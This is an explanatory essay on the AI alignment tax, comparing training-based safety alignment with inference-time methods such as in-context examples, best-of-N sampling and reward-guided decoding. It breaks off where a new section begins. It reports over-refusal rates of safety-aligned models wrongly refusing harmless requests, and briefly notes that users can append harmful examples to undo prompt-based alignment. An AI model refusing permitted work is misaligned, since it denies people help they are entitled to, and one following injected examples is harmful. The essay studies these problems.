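# Do Inference-Time Alignment Methods Remove the Alignment Tax or Relocate It?

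## What the alignment tax is and what it would mean to remove it

An alignment tax is any loss of performance, or any extra expense, work or delay, that comes from making an AI model behave as its developers intend, compared with leaving the model alone. Examples include a lower score on a mathematics test, a higher computing bill, months of researchers' time and slower answers. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only options are an unaligned system or none. Real cases should fall in between.

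The size of the tax matters because developers can choose not to align their models. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI worried that fewer developers would use alignment if it made models worse at tasks people care about.

Most of the evidence for the alignment tax comes from training. Developers usually align a language model by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's behaviour while people are using it. Its supporters expect this to preserve the model's abilities. Whether it removes the tax or moves it elsewhere depends a good deal on what one counts as part of the tax.

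### Leike's three taxes and his exchange rate

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's early alignment work, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means that the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a finished pretrained model into an aligned one that is fit to release. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's first instruction-following model, cost 5–20% of what its parent GPT-3 had cost to develop. Getting from the pretrained model to a releasable aligned one took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike wrote.

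Benchmark points are an awkward unit for measuring the tax, so Leike proposed converting a performance tax into computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation per request to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the system keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model's score does twice the computation, so its tax is 100%.

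In Leike's other example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. The tax is then 3 × 10% = 30%, not the 4 × 10% = 40% that Leike gives, because the unaligned model would also have written one answer to each of those tasks. The 40% figure is right only if the system discards its first answer and then draws four new ones. That could happen, since the system needs some way to identify the hard 10%, but a well-designed system would keep the first answer as one of the four. In general, using best-of-N on a share p of requests increases compute by p × (N − 1), or by p × N if the first answer is discarded.

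Under this conversion, an inference-time method that samples every answer twice has a 100% tax even if no benchmark score drops, because Leike's terms count computation used to protect performance as part of the tax. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods that treat the model as a black box, because their sample counts multiply the computation for each query by a fixed factor.

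The conversion also has limits. It assumes that more compute can restore the lost ability, which fails when the model no longer recalls a fact in any sample. It ignores how long the user waits, because writing two answers in parallel doubles the compute but barely changes the delay. Leike counts refusals as a performance tax, citing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety restrictions got in the way of some legitimate uses. The conversion fits refusals badly too, because a model that refuses a harmless request every time will refuse it in all 100 samples of a best-of-100.

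How large a tax is tolerable depends on how the model is used. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because customers can switch easily. A much higher tax can be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%.

### What training costs the model

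The standard early example of an alignment tax is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model trained only to predict text. Contractors wrote example answers for it to imitate, then ranked its outputs. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers roughly as the contractors would, and then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train GPT-3 to produce high-scoring answers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but scores on several academic tests fell. To counter this, the team mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back into the process.

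| Test, largest (175-billion-parameter) models | GPT-3 | After PPO | PPO with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), no examples in prompt | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
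| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending), no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had mitigated most of the losses, which is fair for prompts that contain worked examples. Without examples, the remedy recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. It also doubled the training time, although the final InstructGPT still took only 60 petaflop/s-days to train, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

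Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the alignment tax during training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the kind of training used for InstructGPT.) They aligned a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, by repeatedly sampling several answers, keeping the one the reward model scored highest and training on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The team tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small add-on to the weights, and several other remedies. All of them reduced the forgetting but gave up some of the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. It beat replaying old training text on two of three benchmarks, probably because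 the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the original data.

These models are old by now, but the problem also appears in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain uses long chains of thought.

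Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut reasoning accuracy to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B was built scored 40.8%, so the safety training more than undid the reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a test of graduate-level science by 8 points and slightly increased harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

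### How far better training shrinks it

If training causes the alignment tax, better training might avoid it, so inference-time methods should be compared with improved training too. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the tax arises because safety examples are usually written by a different model. They had the target model rephrase the examples in its own style before training on them. On a smaller version of s1.1, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased data left it at 48.7%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Safety fell a little, with the share of safe responses on one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) dropping from 98.8% to 91.2%.

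Other work tries to prevent forgetting during training. Each training step moves the weights in a direction called a gradient, and a direction that improves safety may also damage other abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) defines the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. To reduce it, the method computes gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, then removes the part of each safety step that lies along those directions. In symbols, a safety gradient g becomes g − U(Uᵀg), where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to protect. The remaining step is perpendicular to those directions, so if it is small enough, it leaves performance on the reference examples unchanged. This guarantee covers only the abilities that the examples represent.

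Projection's results are good but uneven. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 64.3 to 51.9; with projection, the score was 64.0. Projection also recovered about half the loss on a test of robustness to misleading wording. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the untouched model scored 73.5 and the ordinarily trained model 72.1, while the projected model did slightly worse at 70.6. On Llama-3.1-8B, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost in instruction-following, but one safety score reached only 45.8, compared with 59.4 under ordinary training. A single round of training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

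*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related projection to reasoning models of up to 671 billion parameters. It alters a safety step only when the step conflicts with the gradient for reasoning, and then makes the smallest change that ends the conflict. The paper describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", which is nearly right if one looks only at capability. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.4 to 73.8.

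Safety training made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of them across three test sets. The version whose training included harmless prompts that look dangerous refused 22.3%, and the version without that training refused 47.7%. The capability scores also seem to belong to the version trained without those prompts, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's exactly. So the model that kept its mathematical ability was probably one that refused nearly half of these harmless prompts. Of the four other safety-trained models in the comparison, three refused more than 22.3%, and the fourth refused only 2% but was far less safe. By the standards of the field 22.3% is a good result, but the rise from 4.7% makes it hard to say that the tax was eliminated.

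### Where inference-time methods act

Following a request through the model shows what the alternatives to training can change. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt's tokens pass through a series of layers. The model's weights determine the arithmetic in each layer, and the temporary numbers this arithmetic produces for a particular prompt are called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

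Training-time alignment replaces the weights, which *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes as a change from θ to θ′ with everything else left as it was. Inference-time methods keep θ and step in at some other point on the path. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort them by when they do so:

- **Before decoding**, a developer can put examples of good behaviour into the prompt, have a second model rewrite the prompt, or run a classifier that stops dangerous requests.
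- **During decoding**, the system can add a steering vector to the activations to push behaviour in one direction, or adjust the probabilities of the next token with the help of a small aligned model or a reward model.
- **After decoding**, it can correct a finished answer with a second model or block it with a classifier. Choosing the best of several finished answers also fits here.

Many of the methods that act during decoding share one rule. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives it as

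score(next token) = log π(next token | prompt, text so far) + w · r(prompt, text so far, next token)

where π is the unmodified model's probability, r is a reward for the text including the new token, and w sets how much the reward counts. With w at zero the model behaves as it always did. As w grows the reward takes over, and the model's own knowledge of what a sensible next word would be counts for less and less. So leaving the weights untouched does not by itself protect capability. A method can damage an answer without damaging the model, although switching the method off does restore the original, which is more than one can say for retraining.

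### The case for and the case against

Pan and colleagues favour training-free alignment methods. They argue that fine-tuning may overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, needs costly data and computing, and is impossible for outsiders when a company keeps its weights private. In their view, training-free methods avoid the cost of training, often work on closed models, and "better preserve the original knowledge" because they change few parameters or none.

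Critics of inference-time alignment make separate arguments, often while promoting methods of their own. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) write that decoding-time methods often add computation, degrade utility and transfer poorly between models, then propose a decoding-time method meant to do better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who propose a training method, say that intervening at test time "invariably" adds latency and makes the system more complex. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) provides direct evidence that intervention can reduce utility. In its comparison of base models guided by aligned ones, the guided model did worse than the base model alone for several combinations of models and tasks.

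The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues list much the same problems under open challenges: methods that alter activations can hurt unrelated tasks, most methods add latency, and protection may fail on unfamiliar or adversarial requests. Shen and colleagues concede that many methods relying on outside guidance or search add little work per request. They object that someone has to build a dataset or derive a safety vector afresh for each model before using these methods.

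The survey's own experiment shows how much the choice of method matters. Pan and colleagues tested one method from each of their groups on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model that already had safety training. Without any of these methods, the model withstood 37.6% of a set of adversarial attacks and refused 5.1% of harmless questions.

- With examples in the prompt, it withstood 66.6% of the attacks and refused 15.9% of the harmless questions.
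- With activation steering, it withstood 97.8% and refused 0.8%.
- With a method that checks the request repeatedly, dropping random parts of it each time, it withstood 98.0% and refused 36.1%.

The fine-tuning method they chose for comparison, SafeDecoding, withstood 94.6% of the attacks and refused 54.4% of the harmless questions. These numbers make the steering method look free of tradeoffs, but the comparison omits speed and accuracy on ordinary tasks, where critics expect the losses to appear. SafeDecoding is also an odd choice to represent fine-tuning. As Shen and colleagues describe it, it blends the original model's predictions with those of a fine-tuned copy while generating the answer, which makes it an inference-time method that also requires training.

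The definition of the alignment tax can by itself decide whether inference-time methods remove it. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model loses through fine-tuning on safety data. Under this definition, a method without fine-tuning has no safety tax, no matter how slow it is or how many harmless questions it refuses.

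### A test for removal

A fair test has to count costs wherever they fall. Seven headings cover the ones that the critics raise and the experiments measure.

| Heading | What counts as a higher cost |
|---|---|
| Capability | Lower accuracy or quality on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding or factual questions |
| Overhead and latency | More computation per request, or a longer wait for the first word or the end of the answer |
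| Over-refusal | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Scope | Protection that holds for fewer kinds of request, models or settings |
| Jailbreak resistance | A higher attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model ends up fulfilling when someone is trying to get round its safeguards |
| Brittleness | Results that swing more with small changes in settings, prompts or models |
| Set-up cost | More data, training of helper models or tuning before the first request |

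Suppose an inference-time method makes a model as aligned as training would. The method has removed the tax if the capability loss from training disappears and nothing else gets worse. It has relocated the tax if one burden shrinks and another grows, and it has reduced the tax if the total burden shrinks. A method can relocate and reduce the tax at once, for example by replacing a large loss of accuracy with a small delay, which would often be a good trade. Many experiments compare the method only with the unmodified model, not with a model aligned by training. They can show whether the method adds burdens of its own, but they cannot show that it is better than training.

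A method fails the standard for removal if even one entry rises. But it can easily pass by accident, because an unmeasured entry looks the same as one that did not rise. SAVeR², for example, would pass if judged only on its capability scores.

To say that a tax has been reduced, one needs a common unit for the total as well as a completed table. Adding 3 points of MMLU to 200 milliseconds and a 10-point rise in wrongful refusals requires deciding what each is worth, and a hospital and a games company would decide differently. Leike's conversion into computing handles capability and overhead reasonably well, but it is of little use for brittleness or narrow scope. The total also depends on how many requests the model will serve, because set-up happens once and overhead recurs with every request. Where no reasonable unit exists, one can still say which entries rose and which fell, and leave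 the weighing to whoever deploys the model.

The level of alignment has to stay fixed because the easiest way to cut the tax is to align the model less. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training s1.1-32B on the SafeChain dataset lowered its reasoning accuracy by about 7 points, while training it on DirectRefusal lowered it by about 31. But the SafeChain model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions, so its smaller loss may partly reflect weaker alignment. Dividing points lost by harm prevented doesn't correct for this, since eliminating the last harmful answers may reduce accuracy much more than eliminating the earlier ones. The only clean comparison would bring both models to the same harmful-answer rate and then measure their accuracy.

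## Aligning a base model with examples in the prompt

One way to avoid losing abilities in alignment training is to skip the training and put examples of good behaviour in the prompt. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a lone question with more questions. After several questions with helpful, polite answers, the likeliest continuation is another helpful, polite answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. The best-known version for alignment is URIAL, which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. (They are a different team from the Lin and colleagues who averaged weights.)

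### Why a few examples might be enough

URIAL is based on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 training examples. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*), and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a prompt that sets the format should achieve most of what alignment training does.

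Lin and colleagues had an aligned model write an answer, then checked at each position how highly the base model ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or the beginnings of refusals and safety warnings. The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

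This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at every position the base model was given the aligned model's earlier words and only had to continue an answer that had already started well. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, since one early "cannot" can make the answer a refusal instead of a set of instructions.

### How URIAL works

1. The prompt opens with a fixed set of rules. They describe the format of the conversation, tell the assistant to be helpful, polite, honest and harmless, and let it refuse controversial topics.
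2. Three fixed questions and answers follow. The first asks about types of renewable energy, the second how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third how best to torture a friend who stole money. The ordinary answers open warmly, give a numbered list and end with a short summary. The answer to the torture question declines, comforts the user and suggests something constructive.
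3. The user's question comes next, laid out like the example questions.
4. The base model continues the text, always choosing the likeliest token.

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a benchmark they had assembled with 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for the official tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored higher with URIAL than its tuned version did, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower, 4.33 to 4.47.

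They also argued that tuned models forget knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had, while the tuned version answered that it had not. Such examples show that forgetting can happen, but not how often. URIAL's factuality score was higher than the tuned model's for Mistral-7B (4.50 against 4.29) and lower for Llama-2-7B (4.16 against 4.26). The paper cites stronger evidence from other researchers, who found that one instruction dataset lowered Llama-13B's score on the MMLU knowledge exam from 42.5 to 30.3. That is a good argument against that dataset, but other training data may do much less damage. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

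### The re-test on MT-Bench

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models and on an established test, MT-Bench, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. They used a version of the prompt that replaced the detective and the torture question with a maths problem and a recipe for deep-frying turkey.

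| Base model | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

For the first two models in the table, which come from the original study, URIAL still beat tuning on the first turn but lost its lead on the follow-up questions. For the other models, URIAL trailed tuning on both turns, and by much more on the second. GPT-4-Base, for example, was 1 point behind on the first turn and 4 points behind on the second.

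Part of the gap probably comes from abilities the model learned during tuning. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on mathematics, where the tuned model scored 7.85 and 7.35. GPT-4-Base, by contrast, came closest to the tuned GPT-4 in mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) and fell furthest behind in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). It is hard to believe that GPT-4-Base lacked the knowledge for the humanities questions, so the prompt must have failed to bring it out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples differ between models, and that nobody chose URIAL's examples for these newer models.

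URIAL removed no ability from any of these base models. But by 2024 alignment training added a lot of ability that a developer who relied on URIAL would have missed.

Adding two-turn examples to the prompt partly fixes the second-turn problem. URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange, so Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three new two-turn ones under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, closing a little over half the gap between the original URIAL and the tuned model's 7.73. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same additions closed a little under half the gap. Adding six examples worked no better than adding three.

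### How fragile the results are

Some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to pick tokens. Lin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The unprompted model's score was sensitive to these settings, while the tuned model's barely changed. URIAL's scores were stable except when sampling was most random.

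The content of the examples matters more. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions and changed the answers, with these first-turn results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Examples in the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Correct answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| The same answers, each moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from a different category | 3.73 | 4.36 |
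| Correct answers without their questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |

Bad examples are therefore worse than none, and more of them can do more damage. The written rules made no clear difference. Lin and colleagues found that a second set of three well-made examples scored about the same as the first (4.64 against 4.63), so URIAL works with different sets of good examples, at least on their test. Examples chosen for one model don't always help another, though. Two extra examples chosen for Mistral-7B lowered the first-turn score of the larger Mixtral-8x22B from 8.28 to 7.79, while three raised it to 8.58.

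Adding more examples helps only up to a point. With random examples from SkillMix, a high-quality instruction dataset, first-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, and second-turn scores fell below those of the unprompted model. Selecting examples carefully worked better than adding more. When Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61. They chose it by MT-Bench score, so some of the gain may not extend to other tasks. The search also adds set-up work that the original three examples don't require.

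Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the same SkillMix examples that they put in prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better than training on the first turn with 3 to 30 examples, and training caught up only with 2,000 or more. On the second turn, training did better at every number of examples, even though the training examples had only one turn. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who has 20 good examples and needs only single answers.

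Most deployed models have already had alignment training, and adding examples to their prompts can make them perform worse. Adding URIAL to the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered its average score from 7.55 to 7.21.

### What the prompt costs to run

The URIAL prompt is 543 tokens long with one example, 1,011 with three and 2,026 with eight. Mistral-7B's answers average 186 words, or about 280 tokens at the prompt's rate of 1.5 tokens per word. If the question takes 50 tokens, a request involves about 330 tokens without the prompt and about 1,340 with the three-example prompt, four times as many. With eight examples, it involves seven times as many. Response time grows by less than the token count, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt all at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

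Caching removes most of this cost. Because the URIAL prompt never changes, a server can process it once and keep the intermediate results for every later request. Each new token must still look up the 1,011 stored ones. In a model with L layers of width d, this takes about 4Ld operations per stored token, while the rest of the work takes about two operations per weight. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096 and 7.3 billion weights, so the extra work per token is

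4 × 32 × 4,096 × 1,011 ≈ 0.53 billion operations, on top of about 14.6 billion.

The overhead is just under 4%, plus about 130 megabytes of memory for the stored results. Caching works only if the examples stay the same. Lin and colleagues also tried retrieving the most similar examples for each question from a collection of 800,000, which requires processing a new prompt every time. On Llama-2-7B this scored 3.72, compared with 4.33 for URIAL's fixed examples.

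The prompt still takes up room in the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. URIAL's 1,011 tokens fill a quarter of a 4,096-token window, 3% of Mistral-7B-v0.2's 32,000 and less than 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,000. Longer sets of examples take up much more room. About 50 SkillMix examples fill the Mistral window, so 30 would use about 60% of it. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) gave 24 examples to a small model with a 4,096-token window, and the quality of its answers collapsed, probably because the examples overfilled the window.

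Dropping the examples partway through the answer reduces inference time further. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* that examples mainly affect the first ten or so tokens. Their method, PICA, generates ten tokens with the examples in place and saves the activations at the markers between question and answer. It then deletes the examples, inserts the saved activations and lets the model finish. On Llama-2-7B, PICA was 5.45 times as fast as ordinary in-context examples and the unprompted model was 5.81 times as fast, so PICA took about 7% longer than using no examples.

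Liu and colleagues measured this on answers of exactly 4,096 tokens, without other decoding speedups, so a server that already caches its prompt would gain much less. PICA matched or beat ordinary examples on most qualities, but it often did badly on requests for lists, where each new item seems to need fresh guidance. A developer could instead train the model to behave as though the prompt were there, but that would reintroduce the training that prompting avoids.

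### Newer base models

All the MT-Bench results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Later work somewhat supports both sides of the debate over superficial alignment.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the vague original claim with a measurable one. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

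C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

A prompt, a set of training examples, and a small add-on to the weights all count as programs. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

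That result supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that prompts work as well as training. URIAL-style prompts gave modest gains at the shortest lengths, and training on a few examples overtook them as the permitted length grew. Full post-training also raised the best mathematics score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the small model SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included training material for that test, which may explain part of the rise.

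In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller intervention than a prompt. They fixed the first two tokens of the answer, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the base model Olmo-3-7B continue. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. That training had itself raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The average answer grew by 40%, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but the opening also helped when answers with and without it had the same number of tokens.

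This weakens the case that the mathematics gap on MT-Bench came from abilities only tuning can add. However, base models in 2025 were trained differently from those in 2023. The later stages of Olmo-3's pretraining included synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which begin with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model, opening with "Chicken" also produced reasoning. So the two tokens bring out reasoning that developers had already trained into the model, at a stage they don't call alignment.

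The gap between URIAL and a tuned model also depends on how much tuning the tuned model has had. In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's English tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.85 out of 5 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning. For EuroLLM 9B, whose tuning did not include training on human preferences, the scores were 4.27 and 4.29. URIAL seems able to replace light instruction tuning, but not the longer process that most developers now use.

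### Harmful requests

Base models have some tendency to refuse before anyone aligns them. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% on harmful queries. Examples can raise this considerably, as the safety scores from Ponce and Etchegoyhen show (out of 5, in English):

| Model | Unprompted | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
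| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

With URIAL, the two larger models came close to their tuned versions, but the small ones remained unsafe. The protection was also weaker outside English. In Spanish, a Llama model scored 3.69 with three examples, compared with 4.93 after tuning, though twelve examples raised its score to 4.85. Small models also had more basic problems. Llama 3.2 1B with URIAL wrote endless text or irrelevant code in 13.4% of its answers.

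Examples that improve safety compete for prompt space with examples that improve helpfulness. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much single examples changed a base model's scores. Examples that refuse a harmful request and then offer useful advice raised safety by 2.19 points on average, while examples of ordinary questions raised it by at most 0.15. The best ordinary examples raised helpfulness by 1.69, while the refusals raised it by only 0.51. Lin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on Llama-2-7B when they increased the number of examples from three to eight. Safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but every other score fell, including helpfulness, which dropped from 4.22 to 4.08. This is a small version of the usual alignment tax, even though no weights changed.

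These safety scores are hard to compare between papers. Lin and colleagues, using ChatGPT as the judge, gave the tuned Mistral-7B a safety score of 4.75. Liu and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge on the same benchmark, gave it 2.00. The in-context examples from Liu and colleagues brought Llama-2-7B only to 1.98, far below URIAL's 4.29. Some of that difference must come from the examples and some from the judge, but the two papers give no way to separate them.

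Deliberate attacks are a bigger worry, because a base model imitates the examples it sees, as the experiment with mismatched answers showed, and a user can add examples of bad behaviour after the developer's good ones. Small changes to the start of an answer can also affect safety. Wang and colleagues found that opening with "Okay," made Olmo-3-7B refuse less and give more harmful answers, while an almost identical opening that improved its mathematics made it refuse more selectively. The closest thing to a measurement of jailbreak resistance is an experiment in Pan and colleagues' survey, where examples helped Llama-2-7B-chat withstand more attacks, but that model already had safety training.

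### Entries under the seven headings

| Heading | In-context examples, compared with alignment training |
|---|---|
| Capability | Worse on most models: 0.1 to 2.5 points out of 10 on MT-Bench in the table above. The weights forget nothing, but the model misses what tuning would have taught it. |
| Overhead and latency | About four times the tokens per request without caching; just under 4% more computation with it. |
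| Over-refusal | Unknown for base models. On the already tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, wrongful refusals rose from 5.1% to 15.9%. |
| Scope | Narrower: weaker on follow-up questions, on small models and in some languages. |
| Jailbreak resistance | Largely unknown for base models. On direct harmful requests, the larger models come close to tuned ones. |
| Brittleness | Higher: results vary more with the examples, the decoding settings and the model. |
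| Set-up cost | Much lower: three handwritten examples, or a search through about 100 candidates for a better set. |

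## Choosing among samples with a reward model

Selection methods sample several candidates from the model and use a reward model to choose among them, whereas examples in the prompt change what the model is likely to write. Selection methods differ mainly in how often they apply the reward model, which can be once per finished answer, once every few words, or at every token.

### Best-of-N sampling

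Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose which of N sampled answers the user receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, credits the method with being simple, needing no extra training and working with almost any model, but the reward model itself still has to be trained.

The cost depends on how often the model gives a good answer unaided. Suppose the judge is perfect and the model gives a good answer with probability p. The chance that N samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so 95% certainty requires

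N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Chance that one answer is good | Samples needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

For small p, the number of samples is roughly 3/p. Even the 29 samples in the second row amount to a 2,800% tax under Leike's conversion. The system also cannot stream an answer to the user, even if the model writes all the answers in parallel, because it cannot choose one until all of them are finished.

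### ARGS: guiding every token

Best-of-N throws away nearly everything the model writes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, tried to avoid this by consulting the reward model at every token. They used an early version of the scoring rule that many decoding methods share, where w sets how much the reward counts. Each step works as follows:

1. The model lists its k likeliest next tokens.
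2. The reward model scores the text with each of these tokens added.
3. The system adds w times the reward to the model's own score and takes the token with the highest total.

Suppose the model scores one token at −0.5 and another at −1.2, and the reward model gives the resulting texts 1.0 and 1.6. Adding the reward, weighted by w = 1.5, to each token's score gives totals of 1.0 and 1.2, so the second token ranks higher even though the model gave it a lower probability.

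On a version of LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over ordinary decoding, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good in 64% of comparisons. With the smaller OPT-2.7b and ten candidate tokens, generation took 1.9 times as long and the reward rose by 6.8%. Khanov and colleagues graded the answers with the same reward model that had guided them, so some of the reward gains may be specific to that model. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't have this problem. Increasing the weight on the reward raised the average reward only up to a point, after which it fell, and made the answers less relevant to the prompt.

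### Making fewer calls to the reward model

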